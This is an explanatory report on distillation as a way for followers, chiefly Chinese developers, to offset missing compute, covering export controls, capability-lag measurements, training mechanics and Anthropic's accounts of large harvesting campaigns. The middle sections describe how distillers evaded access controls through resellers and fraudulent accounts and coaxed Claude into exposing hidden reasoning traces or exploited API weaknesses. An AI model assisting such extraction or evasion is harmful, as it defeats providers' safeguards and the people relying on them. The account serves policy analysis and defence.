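# Distillation as a Way Around Chip Export Controls and Compute Advantages

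## Compute, chip controls and the lead they are meant to protect

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They can also distill other companies' models, which has made distillation a matter of trade and security policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, partly to keep American developers ahead. But those developers sell access to their best models over the internet, so a Chinese company that cannot buy enough chips can still, with some effort, send an American model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

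In this debate, leaders are the developers that build frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given date), and followers are those that trail them, usually with much less compute. Compute is the computing power used to develop, train and run models, which in practice means advanced chips and the hours they run. If followers can make up for missing compute by training on answers from a leader's models, chip controls and any plan that relies on a lasting lead provide less time than they appear to.

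### Making a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on numbers called weights, of which Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

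Training is the search for good weights. It starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. This occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but tends to continue a text rather than answer a question, so the developer then uses post-training to shape its skills and behaviour.

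Post-training has two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects good example answers and trains the model to imitate them. This takes far less text than pretraining. Nathan Lambert gives a figure of 20 billion tokens for Olmo 3, an open American model, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as solving a maths problem or fixing a bug in a program, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. SFT examples can come from anywhere, including a rival's model. RL attempts have to come from the model being trained ("on-policy"), so a developer cannot simply buy them, and generating them takes most of the compute that RL needs.

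The final training run for a released model is also a small part of a developer's R&D compute spending. Beforehand, the developer runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, worked out the split for three companies. They used an earlier estimate for OpenAI and the documents that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), filed when they went public in January 2026.

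| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are estimates with wide error bars, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. Still, all three companies used most of their research compute to find out what works. Denain and Wu infer that a competitor who can learn this from the frontier might repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. Such a competitor should need fewer experiments and so put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to test it well.

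Serving customers adds to these sums, because every reply briefly occupies chips. A company short of chips has to choose between answering users and training the next model.

### What a customer sees

Most leading American companies keep their models' weights on their own machines and sell access through an API, the interface customers use to send requests to a model. Customers receive text, but not the weights, the training data or the training recipe. Most American companies also withhold the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of using deception to get these traces from OpenAI's API. Google initially showed the traces of its Gemini models but soon hid them, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. By contrast, nearly all the leading Chinese models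 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights.

What the API holds back explains why the word "distillation" now has two meanings. It goes back to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained a small network, the student, to reproduce the full set of probabilities that a large one, the teacher, gave to all the possible answers. Take a network that reads handwritten digits. It may be almost certain that a scrawl is a 2 and yet rate a 3 as a thousand times likelier than a 7. These tiny numbers record which digits resemble each other, information that the bare label "2" lacks. To make them count in training, the paper introduces a temperature T:

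p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the teacher's raw score for answer i. Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T flattens them, so the 3 and the 7 gain weight. The student has its own softened probabilities q_i and learns by minimising −Σ_i p_i log q_i, which is smallest when each q_i equals p_i.

For a language model, the sum in the 2015 distillation method covers a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens at every position in the text. An API customer receives only the token the model produced, sometimes with the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. The method therefore works for a developer that owns the teacher or has downloaded its weights, but not for one that has only API access. Developers trying to catch up with a rival instead collect answers from its API and train on them as text. This is commonly called distillation too, although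 Interconnects prefers the term "synthetic data" and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, calls the popular usage inaccurate. Some writers also use the term when the stronger model only grades the weaker one's work.

Providers' terms of service have for years forbidden customers from using model outputs to build competing models. Distillation is unauthorised if it breaks these terms or gets past a provider's access controls, but whether it is also theft is disputed. Until 2026 the clause had little practical effect, and academics and small American developers who trained on such outputs faced no action.

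### The controls and the compute gap

The US Commerce Department issued the first of the current chip rules on 7 October 2022. Exporters now needed a licence to ship to China any chip above certain performance thresholds, or the machinery to make such chips. The department's stated aim was to keep advanced computing away from China's weapons programmes and security services. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had described a wider aim in a speech. He argued that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States should hold as large a lead as it could.

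Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, responded with the H800, a version for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips, and in October 2023 the department extended the rules to cover it. The US government has since both loosened and tightened the controls. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that it was tightening the rules on renting chips abroad. The 2022 rules dealt with hardware and did not stop Chinese companies from buying answers from American models.

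More recently, the lead has also been treated as time in which democracies could slow their AI work. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that they can slow by no more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pass them. Qian then asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

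The compute gap is easier to quantify, though the available figures measure different things. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the comparison that others most often build on: in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups, and China also has Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, so this ratio doesn't compare the two countries. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the United States at roughly 16 times China's AI computing power.

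Individual training runs show a similar gap. Using data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that the training compute of China's largest language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold elsewhere. At that rate, China needed about two years to reach the level the rest of the world had already reached, which implies a gap of about eightfold (2.9 squared is 8.4). A different statistical fit shortens the two years to one and a half. However, compute alone does not determine which models perform best. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used over seven times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scores higher.

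Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall gap had not changed much up to April 2026, and doubts that it will narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while Chinese companies are constrained by the export controls and a domestic chip industry that is still behind. Smuggled chips, chips rented through foreign clouds and better Chinese chips all help to narrow the gap.

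### Measuring the lag

A follower's lag is the number of months since the frontier first reached the follower's current capability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls this the backward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's current capability. If the leader is G points ahead on some scale of capability and gains r_L points a month while the follower gains r_F, the backward-looking gap is G / r_L months and the forward-looking gap is G / r_F months. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Published lags are nearly always backward-looking, because measuring that gap requires no forecast.

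The usual tool for putting models on a common capability scale is item response theory, which comes from school examinations and estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the simplest version, in which a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the observed results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite of many benchmarks, works similarly but adds a number for how sharply each benchmark's scores respond to capability.

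Using this index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch measured how long it had been since the leading American model scored the same as or lower than the best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The 14-month gap comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024. The newest models in the data are from December 2025.

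A later calculation by Epoch AI compares open-weight with closed models, whatever their country, from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The open models were four months behind on average. This one uses a gentler rule, under which an open model has caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must actually score higher, the four months become six. Since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, the two calculations follow many of the same systems, and I suspect

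 that much of the difference between four months and seven lies in the rule. Epoch AI also thinks the four months may understate the gap, because open-weight developers tune harder for public benchmarks and closed ones hold some of their best models back.

CAISI (2026) provided direct evidence on tuning when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, the model appeared to match American models about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, which it had fixed in advance and which included private tests, the model matched GPT-5, then about eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 60%.

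The lag was shorter in CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed on par with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, reports nearly the same result for cyber skills. UK AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks to attack from end to end. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model just under seven months older. UK AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. DeepSeek's model did worse than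 that range suggests, since on the long attack it fell short of a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It values the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare before the same capability is available without safeguards. It also warns that the figures do not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

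The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the benchmark, as the results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, show. It beat the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. scaling01 measured the same model on two indexes. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, based on a preliminary score of 155.5 that scaling01 computed from the benchmarks then available.

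The forward-looking estimate of the gap is longer. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, at about 161 on the ECI. Kimi K3 was 5.5 points short of that, and scaling01 puts Moonshot's progress at 13.8 points a year. At that rate Moonshot would need almost five more months to match Mythos, which means December, eight months or more after Mythos. The trend for Chinese models as a group gives March 2027, a gap of 11 months. Both dates are rough because they depend on a converted score for Mythos and assume the trends hold.

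Like scaling01, government testers were unimpressed by Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that it was six months behind the frontier overall, and at least four, but added that "the months are denser now". If the frontier speeds up, a constant lag in months hides a growing difference in what the models can do.

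Later estimates of the gap are similar. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and 80,000 Hours puts it six and a half months behind. Ahmed cites a gap of six to seven months from Epoch AI, comparing Z.ai's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. These estimates are probably not independent, because at least some of them are based on Epoch's index.

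Other reports give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. Converting a percentage gap in scores into months requires knowing how fast scores rise, and on a test with a maximum score, the best models cluster near the top however much their abilities differ.

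Most of the careful measurements put the lag between four and eight months, whereas the compute trend of early 2025 implied that China was about two years behind. Distillation is one proposed reason that a follower with a tenth of a leader's compute is only a few months behind. Others are published research, more efficient engineering, and chips that followers smuggle or rent. It is still unclear how much of the missing compute a follower can replace by training on a leader's outputs, and how much the lag would grow if it could not do so.

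## Training on a stronger model's answers

A follower can build a training set by querying a leader's model through an API. Much of the work is choosing which questions to ask and which answers to keep.

### From prompts to a trained student

A follower that wants its model to get better at fixing bugs in large programs first needs prompts, in this case thousands of bugs varied enough that the student can't succeed by memorising a few repairs. Developers write prompts by hand, adapt public material or have a model invent them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Zhipu turned public databases of software vulnerabilities into hacking puzzles and had another American company's best model solve them. Xiaomi took coding sessions and conversations from users of its own MiMo models and replayed them through Claude. Prompts taken from users match what people actually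 ask for, but Xiaomi's also contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users.

The follower then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the replies. A model's answers vary, so the follower may send each prompt several times and keep only the good answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the Chinese companies it accuses went through resellers that spread the traffic over thousands of accounts under false identities. Some also bought logs of other customers' conversations.

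The follower then filters the answers it has collected. For a bug fix, it can run the program's tests and drop every answer that fails. For a maths problem, it can compare the result with a known solution. Essays can't be checked this way, so a person or another model has to judge them. The follower may keep only a small part of what it collected. Interconnects describes most distillation as using a lot of compute to get a few high-quality training tokens.

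Most of the surviving answers go into the SFT set, alongside the follower's own examples. Some developers also use such text earlier, in mid-training, which is a further round of pretraining on selected text just before post-training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists reasoning traces as material for both pretraining and SFT.

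In training, the student reads a prompt x and the teacher's answer, token by token, and the algorithm adjusts its weights to minimise

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here y_t is the token the teacher wrote at position t, and q is the probability the student gave it. L falls as the student gives the teacher's text a higher probability. The 2015 method uses the teacher's full set of probabilities, while the text contains only the tokens picked from them. If the teacher's software picks tokens according to those probabilities, without adjusting them, the average of −log q over many picks is −Σ_i p_i log q_i, the same quantity that the 2015 method minimises at T = 1. Training on the text is therefore a noisy version of the 2015 method at T = 1, and more text averages out the noise. The student mostly misses rare alternatives, since a token with a one-in-a-million chance is hardly ever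 picked.

Finally, the follower has to find out what the student learned. The clean way is to train two copies of the model, one with the new data and one without, and test both on problems that neither has seen. The follower can do this at small scale before it commits to a full run. CNAS points out that outsiders can't run this test, because they lack the follower's starting model, its own data and the answers it collected. Repeating the full run would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

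### Why the working is worth more than the answer

If the teacher answers a hard maths problem with only a number, the student has to learn to go from the question to the number in one step. A reasoning trace breaks this into hundreds of smaller steps, most of which the student can nearly do already. The trace also gives the student perhaps 5,000 tokens to learn from instead of ten, and it includes false starts and corrections, which textbooks usually leave out.

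Records of tool use are valuable for similar reasons. A model that works as an agent opens files, runs commands, reads error messages and changes its plan, sometimes over hundreds of steps. The web has many finished programs but far fewer complete records of how they were written. American developers pay specialist companies such as Scale and Surge to produce expert data. China has no comparable industry, according to the blog Interconnected (a different publication from Interconnects), whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs. One Chinese team had tried domestic suppliers and found the quality poor.

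Interconnected concluded that distillation mainly makes up for missing data. It expected independent start-ups to rely on distillation more than the labs inside Alibaba or Xiaomi, which can use their parent companies' user data. Anthropic's later figures don't fit that expectation well, because they put Alibaba far ahead of everyone else in distillation. One likely reason is that records of shopping or phone use don't contain worked solutions to programming problems.

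The value of a teacher also depends on how far ahead it is. In February 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at agent work, but he expected that advantage to shrink within months. Followers seem to watch closely for stronger teachers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

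Because providers hide reasoning traces, followers worked hard to recover them. Some got Claude to write its reasoning into the visible reply, and others exploited weaknesses in how the API handles the hidden text. One company made more than 12,000 test requests, most of which failed, and built a larger campaign on the methods that worked. DeepSeek's earlier prompts did not collect real traces, because they asked Claude to set out the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete. These explanations may still be good training material, but they are probably tidier than the actual reasoning. Anthropic has since changed how it protects the traces, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites the company's own early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

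### How much text this is

In its February account, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 160 to 400 billion tokens, or eight to 20 times the 20 billion in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set. He thought a tenfold increase on Olmo's set would be very reasonable, and that so much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

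CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the SFT set for DeepSeek's R1 was only 6.4 billion tokens. DeepSeek also released a family of smaller models fine-tuned on data derived from R1, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* notes that this data resembled the data from one of R1's own training steps. So DeepSeek probably used a few billion tokens both to fine-tune R1 and to pass its way of reasoning on to the smaller models.

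CNAS argues that the February harvest, even divided among the three companies, exceeded R1's set by orders of magnitude. Lambert's assumption doesn't bear this out for all of them:

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each | Compared with R1's SFT set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
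| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |

Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on its next model, and guessed that a small team had collected it without most of the company knowing.

The assumption that each exchange is a separate training example is weak, because when a model works as an agent, each request usually repeats the whole session so far. If a session has 20 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens, the requests carry 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens in total, but the finished record is only 20,000 tokens long. Counting the tokens in every exchange would overstate the training text about tenfold, even before any filtering.

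### The campaigns Anthropic reported

Anthropic's later counts are much higher. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, the company attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) reported. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). In September Anthropic described activity by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

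| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million. The periods differ too much for a ranking, and Alibaba's total partly covers the same weeks as the June figure, so the two shouldn't be added. Anthropic says that SenseTime, one of the other two companies, bought logs of other people's conversations with Claude. It says that the second, MiniMax, set up a reseller through a shell company, probably to harvest the exchanges of the reseller's customers.

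All these counts come from Anthropic, which measured traffic on its own systems and competes with the companies it accuses. It linked accounts to companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. CNAS thinks the real volume is probably far larger, because the published numbers leave out undetected campaigns.

The counts also include many exchanges made for purposes other than collecting answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning traces it had already gathered. Moonshot quietly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and showed them the replies. Anthropic knows only that Moonshot saved at least some of these for training. At Lambert's rate, 190 million exchanges would make 1.9 to 4.75 trillion tokens, closer to the size of a pretraining corpus than of any SFT set mentioned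 here. Most of that traffic probably never became training text.

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state newspaper Global Times covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress and said distillation was a standard way to compress models. In September, China's commerce ministry responded to a similar advisory from several US agencies. It called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

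### Distillation in the open

Much distillation happens without fake accounts. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. It found companies selling software to automate the practice and specialist workers preparing the data (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times, November 2026).

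Some projects use very little data. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages, which they assembled by selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. Even at 25,000 tokens an example, the set would total under 270 million tokens, about 1% of the size of Olmo 3's. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

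Alibaba's own researchers published a more systematic version in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents that program together, and trained a smaller model to do the planning. The university, Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because the developer pays for a hard question once and can reuse the answer.

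Western developers also train on the answers of open models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, pretrained its Inkling model itself but used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its supervised fine-tuning. Sequoia is an investor and is arguing for a policy in this piece. Because Kimi is open-weight, Thinking Machines did not need to hide its use of the model. If Kimi learned partly from Claude, American developers may be getting some of Claude's skill indirectly, through a Chinese model.

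### Where it fails

More teacher data doesn't always help. Interconnects reports many cases in which answers from a particular teacher unexpectedly made the student worse, and calls distillation a research problem for that reason. The teacher's answers may skip steps that the student can't make, or include facts the student didn't learn in pretraining, which can train it to make confident claims without the underlying knowledge. On long tasks, the teacher's records mostly show how to continue from the teacher's good position, not how to recover from the student's own mistakes. If neither model can recover from an error, a student that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task about 36% of the time (0.98^50), against 78% for a teacher that gets 99.5% of its steps right.

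RL handles this better because the student trains on situations that arise in its own attempts. A teacher can supply the exercises for RL, and Anthropic says that some campaigns aimed to generate tens of thousands of them, but the student still has to make the attempts itself.

Distillation also seems to suit narrow skills better than broad knowledge. Every example can show a habit such as testing a program before declaring it finished, but the student model can learn a fact from the examples only if one of them contains it. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, which CNAS sees as a possible sign of this. CNAS adds, however, that Chinese developers may be putting their limited resources into profitable skills.

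Anthropic claims a wider effect. It says its own research shows that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about either subject. Anthropic gives no details of these experiments, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Both views can be right if the student learns a general way of reasoning from the teacher and applies it to facts it learned in pretraining.

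In that case small students should lose the most, because they have fewer weights to store those facts in. Reuters describes the usual result as a smaller system that keeps selected skills and costs less to run, not a copy of the teacher. That may be all a factory needs from a model that does one job, and in January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies included distillation in their guidance on industrial AI. A follower that wants to match the frontier in every area needs a large student and enough compute to pretrain it.

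## Using a stronger model as grader and data filter

A follower that trains with reinforcement learning needs tasks for its student model and a way to score the attempts. A leader's model can provide both, and can also help clean the data the follower already has. The leader's answers need not enter the training set, so the amount of text a follower collects is a poor measure of this kind of help.

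### Attempt, score, update

RL is a loop of attempts, scores and updates to the student's weights. Suppose the student makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets three right. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.375. A common method subtracts the average from each score, so the algorithm pushes each correct attempt up with a strength of 0.625 and each wrong one down with a strength of 0.375. The change to the student's weights is proportional to

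Σ_i (r_i − r̄) ∇ log q(y_i | x)

Here x is the task, y_i is the student's i-th attempt, r_i is its score and r̄ is the average score. The gradient ∇ log q(y_i | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. The student then writes new attempts with its updated weights. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the update is zero and the student learns nothing from the task.

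An ordinary program can score maths and much of programming, but not medical advice. Developers have a second language model grade medical advice, usually with a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and two for asking about other symptoms.

A frontier model can write the tasks and rubrics, build the environments an agent works in (simulated computers, files and tests), and grade the agent's work. How capable the grader has to be depends on the task. CNAS points out that checking 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability, whereas judging whether an agent has converted a whole codebase to another language with every feature intact takes a lot.

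Outside the loop, a frontier model can remove duplicates and junk from pretraining text and find subtle reasoning errors in SFT examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges with Claude for this kind of cleaning. The teacher may do no more than decide which texts to keep, so the follower can end up with a better training set that contains none of the teacher's words.

### What a grade costs

A grade is much shorter than a solution. The small reasoning models in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) wrote roughly 9,000 to 11,000 tokens for each competition maths problem. We can assume that a solution takes 10,000 tokens, including 1,000 for the final write-up, that the problem takes 200, and that a grade with a brief reason takes 100. API providers charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads, commonly five times as much.

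| Request to the frontier model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost, in read tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 200 | 10,000 | 50,200 |
| Grade an attempt with its working | 10,200 | 100 | 10,700 |
| Grade only the final write-up | 1,200 | 100 | 1,700 |

On these assumptions, a grade costs about a fifth as much as a solution, or a thirtieth if the grader sees only the write-up. A grader that reasons at length before grading would cost more. RL also needs many grades. Grading 16 attempts costs about half as much as one solution if the grader sees only the write-ups, but more than three times as much if it also sees the working.

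A grade is valuable because it applies to something the student wrote itself, so it determines which of the student's approaches the training algorithm reinforces. The follower can also train a smaller grader on the grades and run it on its own chips.

In February, Anthropic said DeepSeek had made just over 150,000 exchanges with Claude, some of them for rubric grading. It said the grading requests made Claude function as a reward model, whose scores serve as the reward in RL. Writing in Interconnects, Lambert thought DeepSeek was experimenting with rubrics. He considered it extremely unlikely that the grades fed a live RL run, because DeepSeek had spread its access so widely. In a live run, training has to wait for the scores, so a blocked account could leave expensive chips idle.

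The 150,000 exchanges were also probably too few to grade a live RL run. At 16 attempts per task, they would cover about 9,400 tasks once, and DeepSeek used some of them for other things. By comparison, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) sampled 174,760 answers from a single model before RL started, to measure how often it produced certain flaws. DeepSeek could still have used the grades to test its rubrics or train its own grader. Lambert was writing before DeepSeek's July campaign, which was about 80 times larger.

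### Why the student has to do the work

Lambert's main argument is that RL needs the student's own attempts. In the example above, 16 attempts come to 160,000 tokens, and the follower has to generate them on its own chips regardless of which model grades them. Because the best models now need large-scale RL, Lambert had expected the controversy over distillation to die down. He also noted that Chinese labs' published research shows excellent RL infrastructure despite their shortage of chips.

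The student can't learn directly from the teacher's attempts because the formula assumes that the student wrote them. To correct for this, the algorithm has to weight each attempt by the student's probability of writing it divided by the teacher's. This ratio compounds with each token. If the student gives each token 99% of the probability the teacher gave it, the ratio over 10,000 tokens is 0.99^10,000, or about 10^−44, and the attempt has almost no effect on training. The follower can drop the correction and train on the teacher's successful attempts anyway, but that is just supervised fine-tuning.

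Some researchers go further than Lambert and argue that teacher data mostly supplies a starting point for RL, which needs a few successes to build on. A student that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, while a student that solves it once in ten has an 81% chance. Good examples from a teacher can raise the student from the first success rate to the second, after which most of the improvement comes from RL. The follower could also reach the higher rate without a teacher, by generating a great many attempts and fine-tuning on the few that succeed, and DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a pretrained model can learn to reason through RL without example solutions. On this view, losing access to American models would do Chinese developers little harm, because the hard parts of RL are engineering, varied environments that a student can't cheat,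 and reliable scoring.

I find this convincing for the teacher's answers but less so for its other uses. A frontier model can also help with environments and scoring, so a follower may lose more from having a worse grader than from fewer worked solutions.

CNAS argues that the gains compound. A student that starts out stronger solves more of its RL tasks, so it learns from harder ones and develops better strategies. The developer can then distill those skills into the next model's pretraining, which gives that model a stronger start too. The disagreement is over whether a head start grows during RL. If a weaker starting model would reach the same level with more attempts, the teacher saves only the early part of RL training. If some tasks become learnable only once the student has mastered easier ones, the head start grows. CNAS has no measurement of the compounding, and it acknowledges that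 results from today's methods may not carry over to later ones. It expects a frontier grader to have a different effect on problems that take 10 million tokens to solve than on problems that take 10,000.

### Scoring every token

A single grade for a 10,000-token attempt doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. On-policy distillation gives the student much more detailed feedback. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and gives, at each position, the probability that it would have written the same token. The score for the token y_t is

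a_t = log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)) − log q(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Suppose the student wrote a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is +0.59 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −3.9 and training makes it much less likely.

The student therefore gets guidance even after its own mistakes, which the teacher's text rarely covers. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) trace the idea to older work on imitation learning, which found that a small error rate ε on the expert's examples can, in the worst case, lead to a total error proportional to εT² over T steps. Asking the expert about situations the learner reaches reduces this worst-case error, provided the expert can recover from the learner's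 mistakes.

In *On-Policy Distillation*, the start-up Thinking Machines reproduced an Alibaba result in which the method matched RL on reasoning benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models whose developers used the method.

A follower can't use on-policy distillation with most closed models, because the method needs the teacher's probability for each token the student chose. According to *SODA* (2026), developers get only text from GPT-5 and Claude. The standard method also assumes that the teacher and student share a vocabulary. A follower can therefore use on-policy distillation with its own models or with open-weight ones such as Kimi K3, where it can compute every probability itself.

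Researchers have found substitutes that need only text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student when the discriminator scores its answers highly. The discriminator keeps training as the student improves. It can work from teacher answers that the follower collected earlier, so it doesn't need a live connection to the API. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines another approach, which builds a rubric for each prompt by comparing the two models' answers. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher scores the student's answers in words.

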